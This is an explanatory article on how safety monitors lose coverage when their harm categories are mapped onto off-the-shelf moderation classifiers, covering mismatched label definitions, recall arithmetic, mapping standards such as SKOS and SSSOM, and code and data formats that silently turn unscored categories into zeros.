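# Hidden coverage gaps when safety taxonomies are mapped onto off-the-shelf classifiers

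## Background: categories, classifiers and the mapping between them

A safety monitor is software that checks the inputs and outputs of an AI system or an online platform and reports harm by category, such as hate, self-harm or violence. The monitor's taxonomy is the list of these categories and their definitions. To judge content, the monitor uses a classifier, a model that takes a piece of content and returns a verdict or a score for each of its own labels. Many teams write their own taxonomy but use an off-the-shelf classifier from a company that never saw their taxonomy. If the taxonomy includes a harm for which the classifier has no label, the monitor still lists that harm in its reports, often with a number.

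Teams have good reasons to use off-the-shelf classifiers. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional way to build a classifier, which starts with people hand-picking thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content. The model learns only from these examples, not from the written policy, so changing the policy means retraining the model. Few small teams can afford that. Kyodo, a messaging platform whose users have sent over 700 million messages in two years, has six reviewers, and ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026) puts the cost of its whole review system at $260 a month. The system, Coop, is free software from the nonprofit ROOST and checks content with OpenAI's free moderation service.

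Ready-made classifiers are also good at the job their makers built them for. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers. On content moderation, the best specialised models caught as much harmful material as the best general-purpose language models, between 93% and 96%, and the specialised models as a class ran about five times faster. Those rates cover only the benchmark's 11 harm categories, so they don't measure performance on any other category a team needs to cover. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) advises teams to ask how accurate a model is on their own policy, what it costs at their scale, how fast it runs and how easily they can steer it. Cost and speed are easy to look up, but accuracy on a team's own policy is harder to determine.

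### One message, ten categories

An invented monitor for a chat assistant has a taxonomy of ten categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, illicit advice, privacy, election misinformation, manipulation, and code-interpreter abuse (getting the assistant to run code that attacks the machine it runs on). The underlying classifier, also invented, has labels for the first six, which are the six families of OpenAI's moderation labels. The other four also appear in published work. Manipulation is a category in the benchmark by Waibl and colleagues, and the remaining three are on the list Meta publishes for its safety model, Llama Guard.

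A user tells the assistant that a former manager jogs past a certain canal lock at six every morning, asks it to work out her home address, and says she deserves a good fright.

The monitor passes the message to the classifier, which returns six scores between 0 and 1, one for each label. A mapping, meaning a table or a few lines of code, states which labels feed which monitor category. Here it has six entries, and each is one-to-one. Real mappings are messier: *Lost in Localization* (2025) prints the mappings from 11 commercial and open classifiers to a single taxonomy, and in it OpenAI's label for threatening hate feeds both a hate category and a violence category. Next the monitor compares each category's score with a threshold, in this case 0.5, and raises a flag wherever the score is higher. The flag sends the message to a human reviewer and adds one to a count on the dashboard, the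 screen on which the team follows its totals by category. On that screen the message looks like this:

| Monitor category | Classifier label | Score shown | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | hate | 0.00 | no |
| Harassment | harassment | 0.81 | yes |
| Violence | violence | 0.22 | no |
| Self-harm | self-harm | 0.00 | no |
| Sexual content | sexual | 0.00 | no |
| Illicit advice | illicit | 0.17 | no |
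| Privacy | none | 0.00 | no |
| Election misinformation | none | 0.00 | no |
| Manipulation | none | 0.00 | no |
| Code-interpreter abuse | none | 0.00 | no |

The monitor caught the message only because of the remark about a fright. Without that remark, the harassment score might drop to 0.09 and all ten rows would read "no", even though the user would still be asking a stranger to help find a woman's home.

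The zeros in the table can mean two different things. For hate, the classifier scored the message and returned a tiny number, which the screen rounded to 0.00. That zero is evidence that the harm is absent, though how strong depends on the classifier. For privacy, no model scored the message, and some piece of code filled in a zero. It would have done the same for any message, so that zero doesn't indicate whether the harm is present. Readers of the dashboard or the monthly total cannot tell whether a message was scored for a given harm. Some products document the practice of filling in zeros, as OpenAI does for images sent to labels that accept only text. Child-safety hotlines have a similar problem. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) warns that the hotlines' published figures track detection and reporting, not how much abuse takes place.

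### What comes back from the classifier

The invented classifier returns one score per label. Some real products do too, but others return something quite different, which changes what the mapping has to do.

OpenAI's *Moderation* documentation lists 13 fixed labels for its moderation service, with a short definition of each. A response contains one overall flag and, for each label, a true or false result, a score from 0 to 1, and the input types (text, image or both) the score applies to. In the documentation's sample, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which is marked true, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which is marked false. Customers can set their own thresholds on the scores but cannot add labels. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and says policies that rely on the scores may need recalibration. According to ROOST's documentation, Coop does not pin a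 version of the model, so any change to OpenAI's default reaches platforms like Kyodo automatically.

A guard model is a language model that its developers have tuned to judge prompts or responses. The current version of Llama Guard, Llama Guard 4, takes a conversation and a list of 14 categories, coded S1 (violent crimes) to S14 (code-interpreter abuse). According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, it answers "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. The answer contains no numerical score. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* describes wrapper code for the previous version that returns an empty category list for a safe message and leaves the score field blank. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* catalogue page describes how to get a score from the probability of the first word of the answer, but this method gives one "unsafe" score for the whole message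 and none for individual categories. Developers of a monitor that needs ten category scores therefore have to derive them from the codes.

Meta lets developers rewrite the category descriptions in the prompt, which might supply the missing labels. However, *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that guard models tuned on a fixed list of categories need retraining or relabelling before they can take on new ones. Developers can only find out whether a rewritten description is enough for a given model by testing it on the new category.

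Policy-conditioned classifiers drop the fixed list altogether and read a written policy at run time. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) presents a recent one, a small open model for text and images that the French company released in August. The monitor sends the content along with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the content promotes violence. The technical paper, *Shieldstral* (2026), gives the rule that turns the answer into a score. The model produces a raw value for "yes", z_yes, and another for "no", z_no, and the score is

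s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)).

Raw values of 2 for "yes" and 1 for "no" give a score of 0.73. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags content whenever "yes" is more likely than "no".

A model of this kind needs almost no mapping, because the team can turn its own ten definitions into ten questions for the classifier. In its printed mappings, *Lost in Localization* says only that gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's policy-conditioned model, uses the benchmark's taxonomy directly. OpenAI concedes that gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow and expensive to run across a whole platform, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still beat it, so a team has to measure quality for each category. Speed is becoming less of an obstacle. PolicyLM, which the safety company Musubi contributed to ROOST's model collection in October 2026, reads a policy and scores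 several categories in one pass, and is fast enough for live chat according to Ponak and colleagues.

### Precision and recall

Suppose the hypothetical monitor checks 1,000 messages in a day, and 40 of them are harassment. It flags 50 messages for harassment, of which 30 are harassment (true positives) and 20 are harmless (false positives). It misses the other 10 harassing messages (false negatives) and correctly does not flag the remaining 940, which are harmless.

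Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. Recall is the share of the real harm that the monitor flags, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall but reduces precision, because the monitor catches more of the 40 harmful cases and also flags more innocent users.

Now suppose 15 of the same 1,000 messages violate someone's privacy. The monitor has no label for privacy and flags none of them, so recall is 0 out of 15. Precision is undefined because there are no flags. But the monitor also raises no false alarms, so it is right about the other 985 messages. Its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 98.5% for privacy and 97% for harassment, even though it detects no privacy violations. An undetected category gets high accuracy whenever the harm is rare, and most harms on most platforms are rare.

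Precision is also much easier to measure than recall. Reviewers already look at the flagged messages and can count how many were flagged correctly. They never see the harmful messages the monitor missed, so to measure recall, someone has to collect or write examples known to be harmful and run them through the monitor.

### Four states of a category

Whether a zero means anything depends on which of four states its category on the monitor's list is in. Suppose a team has tested its monitor on known harmful examples of hate, harassment, violence and sexual content, but not yet on self-harm or illicit advice.

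The first four categories are supported and tested, meaning the classifier has a label for each and the team knows roughly what share of the harm it catches. That share may be low. For example, in November 2026 OpenAI released an image classifier for child sexual abuse material and published its test results by age, race and sex. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the classifier's main signal caught about 61% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 85% to 90% for the other racial groups reported. This gap is a serious failing, but OpenAI can work on it because the tests measured it.

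Self-harm and illicit advice are supported but untested. Their scores come from a real model and may be excellent, but nobody on the team knows how accurate they are. Child safety was in a similar position for a long time. Before OpenAI's release, platforms looking for new abuse images relied on what Rodriguez and colleagues call "fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers", whose makers published no comparable account of how well they worked. This is partly because possessing the test material is a crime in most countries, so customers cannot simply build their own test sets. OpenAI's classifier is also untested on video, which ROOST notes the company openly acknowledges.

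Privacy, election misinformation, manipulation and code-interpreter abuse are unsupported because the classifier has no usable label for them. A category can also be supported for one type of input and unsupported for another. OpenAI's moderation service accepts both text and images for violence but only text for harassment, hate, illicit advice and sexual content involving minors. The new child-safety classifier is a separate tool that organisations have to apply for. The connection between a platform and a classifier can also create gaps. According to ROOST's documentation, Coop's link to the moderation service passes on text fields, but images need separate configuration. A platform that skips that step doesn't send violent images to the service, which could have flagged them.

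The last state is "not applicable", for a harm that cannot occur where the monitor is running. If the team puts the same monitor on a second assistant that cannot run code, code-interpreter abuse is not a gap there, and the team can mark it "not applicable" on the dashboard instead of showing a score. The other three unsupported categories are still gaps, because users can still ask the second assistant for somebody's home address, for example.

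## Matching the monitor's categories to the classifier's labels

Writing a mapping requires comparing two sets of definitions and deciding which label, if any, can stand for each category. Each of the invented monitor's six labels fitted one category, but real definitions rarely match so well. A label can mean the same as a category, or it can be broader, narrower or partly overlapping, and some categories have no matching label. The monitor's losses depend on which of these cases applies.

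Many of the definitions compared below come from *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026). This audit lists 174 harm categories from 17 taxonomies, with published definitions where they exist, and puts labels from different companies side by side.

### Five relations between a label and a category

A monitor's category and a classifier's label sometimes have almost identical definitions. Perspective API, a comment-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, has a profanity label for "swear words, curse words, or other obscene or profane language". Nvidia's Aegis taxonomy uses the same phrase for its profanity category. A monitor with the Aegis category could use Perspective's label unchanged, and any profanity it missed would be due to the classifier rather than the mapping.

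The violence label in Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's moderation service, is broader than some of the categories a monitor might map it to. It covers physical actions meant to "hurt, injure, damage, or kill someone or something". GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, limits physical violence to living beings and puts damage to property under misconduct, according to the labelling instructions in *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025). Mapping Azure's label to GovTech's category leaves out no physical violence, but the monitor will also flag people who write about smashing up a bus shelter. If 30 of every 100 flags concern only property, precision cannot rise above 70%, however accurately the classifier applies Azure's label.

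For sexual content, the classifier's label can be narrower than the monitor's category. GovTech's category ranges from factual sex education, which the agency treats as a possible concern for under-16s, to explicit material, but Llama Guard's label covers only erotica. Even if every flag is correct, the monitor loses recall because the milder end of the category goes unflagged.

Insults and defamation only partly overlap. Llama Guard's defamation label covers responses that are "both verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation". GovTech's insults category covers personal attacks and mockery aimed at things like looks, intelligence or lifestyle. One example in *Lost in Localization* compares somebody's singing to a seedy karaoke lounge. That is an insult, but it is an opinion, so nobody can prove it false. A sober but invented report that a named accountant stole from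 clients is defamation without any mockery. Some messages are both, such as a jeering post that falsely accuses a named cook of poisoning diners.

Some of the monitor's categories have no matching label in the classifier. Perspective's six labels are toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat, so a monitor that relies on Perspective gets no self-harm score. A label can also match a category in meaning but not apply to the type of input. For example, OpenAI's harassment label applies only to text, so it doesn't cover an insult in an image.

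Categories that share a name may not cover the same content. GovTech's hate category covers eight protected traits, including race, religion, age and disability, but not sexuality, so Tan and colleagues instruct their labellers to put a slur against gay people under insults. A classifier whose hate label includes sexual orientation would put the same slur under hate. Both systems would be working as designed, but the monitor would record a missed insult and a false alarm for hate. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *POLY-GUARD* about privacy violations, which can mean very different things on a social network and in an HR department.

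### Recording that there is no match

Librarians and biologists have long matched one vocabulary to another, and they have standard ways to record the result. SKOS, a web standard for thesauruses and classification schemes, offers five mapping relations: exact, close, broad, narrow and related match. Broad and narrow matches have a direction, and Bioregistry's *Semantic Mapping Vocabulary* includes the rule that if B has a broad match to A, then A has a narrow match to B. The direction matters for a monitor because a label broader than its category lowers precision, and a narrower one lowers recall. A table that only pairs "violence" with "violence" doesn't show whether the label is broader or narrower than the category.

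SKOS has no relation for "no match" or for partial overlap. Its related match is for concepts that are merely associated. A team that used SKOS alone would have to leave privacy out of its mapping, and later readers could not tell whether somebody had searched for a label and found none or nobody had looked.

SSSOM, the Simple Standard for Sharing Ontology Mappings, can record the difference. Each row of an SSSOM table holds a subject, a relation and an object, along with details such as how the match was made and how confident its maker was. Mapping Commons, which develops the standard, allows any relation, including those of SKOS, so a team can use one for overlap. The Mapping Commons' *Class* page for NoTermFound defines it as a placeholder for a missing subject or object and recommends naming the source that was searched. For the invented monitor, a row might have "privacy" as its subject,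 "exact match" as the relation, NoTermFound as the object and the classifier's list of labels as the source.

Mapping Commons' *SSSOM Official Data Model Documentation* also lists an optional field that negates a relation. This is useful for ruling out a plausible but incorrect match, such as treating defamation as an exact match for insults. It is less practical for recording a gap, because a team would need 13 negated rows, one for each of OpenAI's labels, instead of a single NoTermFound row.

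The published mappings between safety taxonomies are much simpler than this. The ones discussed below list labels next to categories, sometimes with a dash, and have no column for the type of relation.

### One taxonomy, many classifiers

GovTech built a classifier of its own, LionGuard 2, and wanted to compare it with its rivals. Tan and colleagues therefore had to map each rival's labels onto GovTech's six categories, four of which have a milder and a more severe level. *Lost in Localization*, by much the same team, repeats the exercise with more classifiers on a benchmark called RabakBench. It consists of 1,341 messages in Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, each with a translation into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. For four of the classifiers the mappings look like this:

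| GovTech category | OpenAI | Azure | Llama Guard 4 | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | hate, hate/threatening | hate | hate | identity attack |
| Insults | harassment | hate | defamation | toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, profanity |
| Sexual | sexual, sexual/minors | sexual | sexual content, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation (severe level only) | none |
| Physical violence | violence, violence/graphic, and the three threatening or violent variants of other labels | violence | violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons | threat |
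| Self-harm | self-harm and its two variants | self-harm | suicide and self-harm | none |
| Other misconduct | illicit, illicit/violent (illegal acts only) | violence (illegal acts only) | four labels for crimes, indiscriminate weapons (illegal acts only) | none |

Azure's hate label maps to two rows because it covers both hateful and insulting messages without distinguishing between them. If a dashboard adds one to both rows each time the label fires, it counts the same message twice. Qwen3Guard, an open guard model not in the table, has an "unethical acts" label that maps to three categories: mild hate, insults and mild misconduct.

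A classifier can also cover one severity level of a category but not another. The milder level of misconduct includes behaviour that is wrong but not necessarily illegal, such as a plan to spread rumours about a woman, one of GovTech's examples. OpenAI, Azure and Llama Guard have no label mapped to this level. A monitor with a single misconduct row would show that row as supported because the labels for crimes map to it, even though no label covers the rumours.

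Conversely, GovTech's taxonomy has no categories for Llama Guard's privacy, specialised advice, intellectual property and elections labels. Tan and colleagues mark these labels with a dash and don't count their flags. *Lost in Localization* maps WildGuard, another open guard model, only to "unsafe". WildGuard does well on the Singlish messages overall, but a monitor could not use its verdict to fill in any specific category.

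### The defamation label

The weakest entry in the table is Llama Guard's defamation label, which the mappers chose for insults. Tan and colleagues publish the results by category as F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

and it is high only if both are high. For the invented monitor's harassment category, with a precision of 60% and a recall of 75%, it comes to 67%. For insults, the six classifiers scored as follows on RabakBench and on BeaverTails, a large English test set:

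| Classifier | Label used for insults | F1 on RabakBench | F1 on BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | insults | 56.1% | 41.0% |
| OpenAI | harassment | 50.5% | 39.2% |
| Azure | hate | 44.1% | 43.5% |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | harassment | 40.7% | 43.0% |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | insults | 29.8% | 49.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | defamation | 3.0% | 0.6% |

Llama Guard 4 did much better in some other categories on the same RabakBench messages, with an F1 of 50.1% for the milder level of hate and 59.7% for the more severe level of self-harm. Its F1 of 3.0% for insults means that at least one of precision and recall was 3% or lower. F1 alone doesn't show which, but recall is more likely because a model with such a narrow label will rarely apply it to ordinary name-calling.

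The BeaverTails figure needs some care because Tan and colleagues also mapped that test set's labels, counting its category "Hate Speech, Offensive Language" as insults. Llama Guard would get no credit for correctly labelling one of those messages as hate. But the same rule applied to OpenAI, Google and Amazon, which also have separate hate labels, and they scored between 39% and 50%. RabakBench's labels follow GovTech's own definitions, so no such mapping of the test set can have lowered the score there.

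In *Lost in Localization*, Llama Guard 3 and PolyGuard, a multilingual guard model, also have a defamation label in place of one for insults, and they scored 1.3% and 1.9% on the Singlish messages. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which was given GovTech's definitions directly and needed no mapping, scored 68.0%. But Google's ShieldGemma scored only 2.5%, even though its harassment label is a reasonable match for insults, with a definition that includes bullying and abuse of another person. A very low score can therefore come from a bad match or from a model that is bad at detecting what its label describes, and someone has to read the definitions to tell which.

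DuoGuard, a smaller guard model with similar labels but none for defamation, has no insults score in the same results. For a team that needs to catch insults, it is hardly worse than Llama Guard, and its gap is visible. By mapping insults to Llama Guard's defamation label instead of writing "none", the mappers made an almost unsupported category look supported. In a benchmark, the low score reveals the problem. A monitor has no such check, and its insults row would keep showing near-zero scores from a real model.

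The choice was also inconsistent. SORRY-Bench, another test set in the LionGuard 2 comparison, has a category for libel, which Tan and colleagues assign to the milder level of misconduct. If Llama Guard flagged a libellous message from that set as defamation, the two mappings together would turn a correct answer into a false alarm for insults and a miss for misconduct. This problem does not affect the main results, which count only whether a classifier flagged a message under any of the mapped categories. *Lost in Localization* relies on overall scores for the same reason, describing them as more robust to the imprecision expected in the mappings. Overall scores are sensible for ranking classifiers but less helpful to a team whose dashboard reports each category separately.

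### A mapping that forgives too much

Nvidia's researchers solved the same problem in the opposite way. In *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model on the Aegis taxonomy, which has 12 core categories and 9 finer ones. To test how often the model named the right category, they used OpenAI's public moderation dataset, which has eight OpenAI labels. For each label, they listed the Aegis categories that would count as correct.

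The lists of accepted Aegis categories vary in strictness. Self-harm and sexual content involving minors each have only one accepted category, while violence has three: violence, criminal planning and illegal weapons. Profanity counts as correct for sexual content, hate, harassment and graphic violence, which are four of the eight labels. Ghosh and colleagues argue that categories overlap, since text with profane or disturbing language may also be hateful or violent. The model's accuracy under this scoring is 92.08%.

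Profanity was one of the model's most frequent answers on this dataset, so it probably accounts for some of that 92%. The label may well describe the text accurately, but it doesn't tell a reviewer whether the message is an attack on a minority or erotica, and Nvidia had split up its categories so that customers could moderate each one separately. Reusing the list as a monitor's mapping would be worse, because a driver swearing about traffic would trigger hate, harassment, sexual content and graphic violence together.

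The 92% and Llama Guard's 3.0% measure different things on different data, so comparing them doesn't show which model is better. But each depends heavily on a table that a few researchers drew up by hand. If the GovTech mappers had used a rule like Nvidia's, they could have accepted either a hate flag or a defamation flag as correct for an insult, and Llama Guard's score would probably have gone up without any change to the model.

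### How much recall a partial match costs

The loss from a partial match is simple to calculate. Take all the harmful messages in one monitor category, and let s be the share that falls within the definition of the label. The classifier catches a share r_in of those. It also catches a share r_out of the remaining messages, either by luck or because they resemble what the label covers. Of N harmful messages, it flags s·N·r_in inside the label's definition and (1 − s)·N·r_out outside it. Dividing the total by N gives the recall for the category:

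R = s·r_in + (1 − s)·r_out

Suppose the label covers 40% of the category, and the classifier catches 90% of what the label covers and 5% of the rest. Of 100 harmful messages in the category, the classifier flags 36 of the 40 that the label covers and 3 of the other 60, so the monitor's recall for the category is 39%. The vendor's tests would correctly show 90% recall, because they use the vendor's own definition.

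Even if the classifier caught everything inside the label's definition, recall would rise only from 39% to 43%. If the team instead found a second label that raised coverage to 80%, with the same catch rates, recall would rise to 73%. In this example, every ten points of extra coverage add 8.5 points of recall, while raising the catch rate inside the definition by ten points adds only 4.

When the label matches the category or is broader, s is 1 and recall equals r_in. When there is no match, s is 0 and recall equals r_out, which can be very low. Kang and colleagues tested 19 guards on material from several professional fields. Their finance examples include insider trading and money laundering, and their legal examples include forged documents and fabricated evidence. Azure, whose four labels are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, caught 0.0% of the harmful finance examples and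 0.3% of the legal ones. The 3B version of IBM's Granite Guardian caught 86.0% and 74.3%, so most of the examples were detectable.

The value of s depends on what a team's own users write, so no vendor can supply it. The same defamation label would cover more of the "insults" on a restaurant review site, where people make false claims about named owners, than in a chat between teenagers. A team can estimate s by having reviewers check what share of known harmful examples fall inside the label's definition. Fifty examples give only a rough estimate. If 20 of the 50 fall inside, the 95% confidence interval for s runs from about 0.26 to 0.54. With the catch rates above, recall could then be anywhere from 27% to 51%, which is still precise enough to show that the vendor's 90% doesn't apply.

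### When a label judges something else

Some mismatches are in what a label describes rather than how much it covers. A definition may describe text that a model should not produce, something a user is trying to do, or a situation the user is in. Egal and Taskin sorted their 174 categories along these lines. They could not classify 30 of them, mostly because the taxonomy gives no definition. Of the rest, 104 describe the model's output, 25 the user's intent, and 15 the user's state or the effect on the user.

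In 10 of those 15, the AI system is the source of the harm, for instance when a user becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Two concern personal information that users give away, and two don't specify the source of the harm. The last, OpenAI's label for self-harm intent, concerns harm that people may do to themselves. None of the 144 is for a child who reveals that another person is hurting them.

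In Egal and Taskin's opening example, a child asks for help with homework about volcanoes and mentions in passing that her arm is sore because her mother's boyfriend loses his temper when she gets things wrong. Suppose a monitor for a homework assistant had a category for children at risk at home. Several existing labels have names or descriptions that seem to match this category, but none is defined in a way that covers her message. Llama Guard's label for violent crimes includes child abuse, but as something a response must not encourage or endorse. Azure lists child abuse under prohibited sexual content. KORA, a child-safety benchmark that more than 30 experts helped develop, has a category called "Domestic Harm, Neglect & Home Instability", but its definition covers content that excuses or plays down bad conditions at home, which her message does not do.

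The count of 104 probably overstates the extent to which these systems check only what a model writes. Egal and Taskin put all six of Perspective's labels under output, though Perspective scores comments that people write. They also put ShieldGemma's labels there, although its definitions refer to the prompt. "Output" in their table often means the content of a text, whoever wrote it. The finding about children doesn't depend on this, since a label for harmful content doesn't identify a person in danger.

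A label's definition doesn't fully determine what a model reacts to, either. Llama Guard's self-harm label is defined as covering responses that enable, encourage or endorse self-harm, while GovTech's category also includes people saying that they want to end their lives. Yet when Tan and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4 on the milder level of self-harm, which covers such statements, its F1 was 55.1%, not far below the 61.4% of OpenAI's service, which does have a label for a speaker's own intent. In the formula, r_out can be substantial when text outside the definition closely resembles text inside it. Despairing messages share much of their vocabulary with messages that encourage suicide, whereas a sore arm mentioned in a question about volcanoes shares very little with anything on Llama Guard's list.

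In August 2026, Egal and Taskin also put five invented disclosures to six consumer chat services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. They scored the 30 replies from R0 (no acknowledgement) to R3 (the kind of open, non-leading question that specialists in interviewing children recommend). No reply reached R3. All six services recognised the harm when a child reported the abuse of a friend and asked how to keep it secret. None did as well when children mentioned their own situation in passing. The test was small, and it measured chatbot replies rather than classifier scores, so it doesn't show what a monitor would have flagged.

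Egal and Taskin give reasons why building a detector for the missing category may not help. Real disclosures are rare, and children often complain about their parents. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 conversations contain a real disclosure, and a detector catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. Only roughly 4% of its about 2,090 flags would be correct. The false alarms would go to child-protection services that already receive too many referrals, and the burden would fall mostly on the families those services help least.

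Even when a flag is correct, the system has no useful way to respond. The classifiers in the audit produce flags so that a system can block, filter or refuse, but blocking a child's message that indirectly asks for help makes things worse. Notifying a parent is dangerous if that parent is the one harming the child. A detector would also have to inspect what children tell chatbots, which is in tension with privacy laws such as the American children's privacy act COPPA and the European Union's GDPR.

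For these reasons, Egal and Taskin don't propose a detector. They want safety evaluations to include a named category for such messages, so that platforms have to report how their systems respond to them, whether or not anything flags them automatically. They compare this to testing against adversarial attacks, which people in the field do even though they know no system will ever be perfectly robust.

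## How an unsupported category comes to score zero

The invented monitor's dashboard shows 0.00 for its four unsupported categories because code put the zeros there, most likely through the common habit of filling in missing values with 0. This is harmless for counts. If a shop has no record of returns from a customer, it can safely set the number of returns to 0. But a classifier score is a measurement, so a category that was never measured has no score.

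### A lookup with a default

A single line in the code that applies the mapping is enough to create a default zero. In Python, the invented monitor might do it like this:

```python
MAPPING = {
    "hate": "hate",
    "harassment": "harassment",
    "violence": "violence",
    "self-harm": "self-harm",
    "sexual content": "sexual",
    "illicit advice": "illicit",
}

def score_categories(label_scores):
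    result = {}
    for category in CATEGORIES:          # all ten
        label = MAPPING.get(category)    # None for privacy
        result[category] = label_scores.get(label, 0.0)
    return result
```

For harassment, the mapping gives the label "harassment", which the classifier scores at 0.81. The mapping has no entry for privacy, so the first lookup returns `None`, Python's empty value. The classifier has no score for `None`, so the second lookup returns its fallback value, 0.0.

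Without the fallback, the second lookup would also return `None`, and the dashboard could show a blank. But the monitor next compares each score with the threshold of 0.5, and Python stops with an error if a program compares `None` with a number. Setting the fallback to 0.0 prevents the crash. The six supported categories work as before, so a test on a few hateful or violent messages would not reveal the problem.

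The same line also hides mistakes in supported categories. If somebody wrote "self_harm" in the mapping, with an underscore instead of a hyphen, the self-harm row would show 0 for every message. An update by the vendor can have the same effect. Mistral AI's sample output for its moderation service includes the label "dangerous_and_criminal_content". On its *Mistral Moderation 2411* page, the company tells customers to move to a newer model, whose updated categories include Dangerous, Criminal and Jailbreaking. If the newer model no longer returns the old combined label, a monitor that still uses that label will show 0 for dangerous content from the day of the switch, without any error.

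### Formats with no room for a missing score

Careful code can still run into a data format that has no value for "not judged". OpenAI's *Moderations* reference page defines every label's score as a number. OpenAI's TypeScript library allows the flags for the two illicit labels to be null (empty), probably because it still accepts older text-only models that lack those labels. But it defines the two matching scores as numbers, so a program written to that definition has no reason to check for a null score.

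A format shared by several classifiers creates more gaps, because each classifier has different labels. Spring AI, a Java framework, has one set of moderation categories for different vendors. Its example for Mistral's service prints flags and scores for 14 categories. Judging by their names, seven of these match labels in Mistral's sample output, which has nine. The other seven, including harassment, self-harm intent and sexual content involving minors, have no Mistral label of their own. *Class Categories*, by Yousri, Gopinathan and Bazolo, describes each flag as either true or false, with no third value. Spring AI's documentation doesn't specify what the seven unmatched flags contain, but a Java true-or-false field is false unless some code sets it. The example also leaves out Mistral's labels for health and for dangerous and criminal content, the second of which is flagged as true in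 Mistral's sample.

A score can also become ambiguous when one program sends it to another. Protocol Buffers, a format Google developed for exchanging data between programs, can handle a number in two ways, according to its *Application Note* on field presence. With explicit presence, a program records both the value and whether anyone set it. With implicit presence, it records only the value. The sender then omits any number equal to 0 to save space, and the receiver reads any missing number as 0. So a received 0 can mean that the sender set the score to 0, cleared it or never set it.

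In proto3, one version of the format, numbers have implicit presence unless the developer adds the word "optional" to the definition. The Protocol Buffers documentation recommends always adding it, and the newer "editions" of the format use explicit presence by default. However, the information can be lost if even one program doesn't track presence. In the note's example, program A tracks presence, sets a field to 0 and sends it to program B, which doesn't. B sends the same data back, and A finds the field unset. In a monitor, this would turn a real score of 0 into "not judged", the opposite mistake. The exchange produces no error because the two programs can read each other's messages.

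Libraries that read a vendor's response can also turn a missing value into a zero. OpenAI's library for the Go programming language replaces any missing or null field with the zero value for its type, which is 0 for a number, false for a flag and an empty string for text. In the documentation's example, an animal's record with no age produces an age of 0. The library keeps the original state in a separate field, and a function called `Valid` shows whether a real value arrived, but a programmer has to know to call it.

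Scores that are still missing at this point may become zeros when somebody stores or combines them. Some database columns don't allow empty cells, and analysts often fill gaps with 0 before averaging. Suppose a platform has 600 text messages with an average harassment score of 0.05 and 400 images that the classifier cannot score for harassment. Filling in zeros for the images lowers the average to 0.03.

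In some calculations, the default zero doesn't show in the result. Suppose a monitor splits a long document into ten parts, scores each one and keeps the highest score. The request for the seventh part times out, the code fills in 0, and the other nine parts score at most 0.12. The dashboard shows 0.12, which looks like the result of a complete check, although the monitor has no score from the classifier for a tenth of the document.

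### OpenAI's scores for images

According to OpenAI's moderation guide, if a customer sends an image without text, the service returns a score of 0 for the seven of its 13 labels that accept only text. A photograph of a banner with a racial slur on it would therefore get the same score for hate as a harmless photograph.

The sample output in the same guide does not follow this rule. It is the result for the frame from a war film, an image sent without text, and none of its 13 scores is exactly 0. Sorted from highest to lowest, the scores are:

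| Label | Score | Applied input types |
|---|---|---|
| violence | 0.86 | image |
| violence/graphic | 0.38 | image |
| harassment/threatening | 0.0022 | none |
| harassment | 0.00116 | none |
| self-harm | 0.00112 | image |
| self-harm/intent | 0.00063 | image |
| illicit | 0.00052 | none |
| illicit/violent | 0.00000037 | none |
| hate | 0.00000032 | none |
| hate/threatening | 0.00000025 | none |
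| sexual | 0.00000023 | image |
| sexual/minors | 0.00000016 | none |
| self-harm/instructions | 0.00000007 | image |

The last column comes from `category_applied_input_types`, the response field that lists the input types each score applies to. An empty list means the score applies to nothing the customer sent, so the number next to it is not a judgement of the image.

The scores don't show which labels the classifier judged. Threatening harassment, a label that doesn't support images, scores about 30,000 times as high as self-harm instructions, a label that does. A dashboard with two decimal places would show 11 of the 13 scores as 0.00, and only four of those would be judgements. A developer who followed the written rule and treated only an exact 0 as "not judged" would wrongly count all seven text-only labels in this sample as judged. OpenAI doesn't explain why the sample and the rule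 differ. The sample may be older than the rule, which is still in the newest version of the guide.

The guide describes the list as the input types that the score applies to, which fits all 13 rows of the sample. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) instead describes it as the input types that "triggered" each category. A reader of that description could easily take an empty list to mean that the service had checked the image and found nothing. The sample contradicts the description, because it lists "image" for sexual content even though the score is close to zero and the flag is false.

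When a post has both text and an image, a non-empty list still doesn't show that both were checked. According to the reference page, the list for harassment can contain only "text". Suppose a user posts a picture with a cruel insult written across it and the caption "Monday again". The harassment score would be low and the list would contain "text", because the service scored the caption but not the insult in the picture. A label covers the whole post only if its list includes every type of input in the post.

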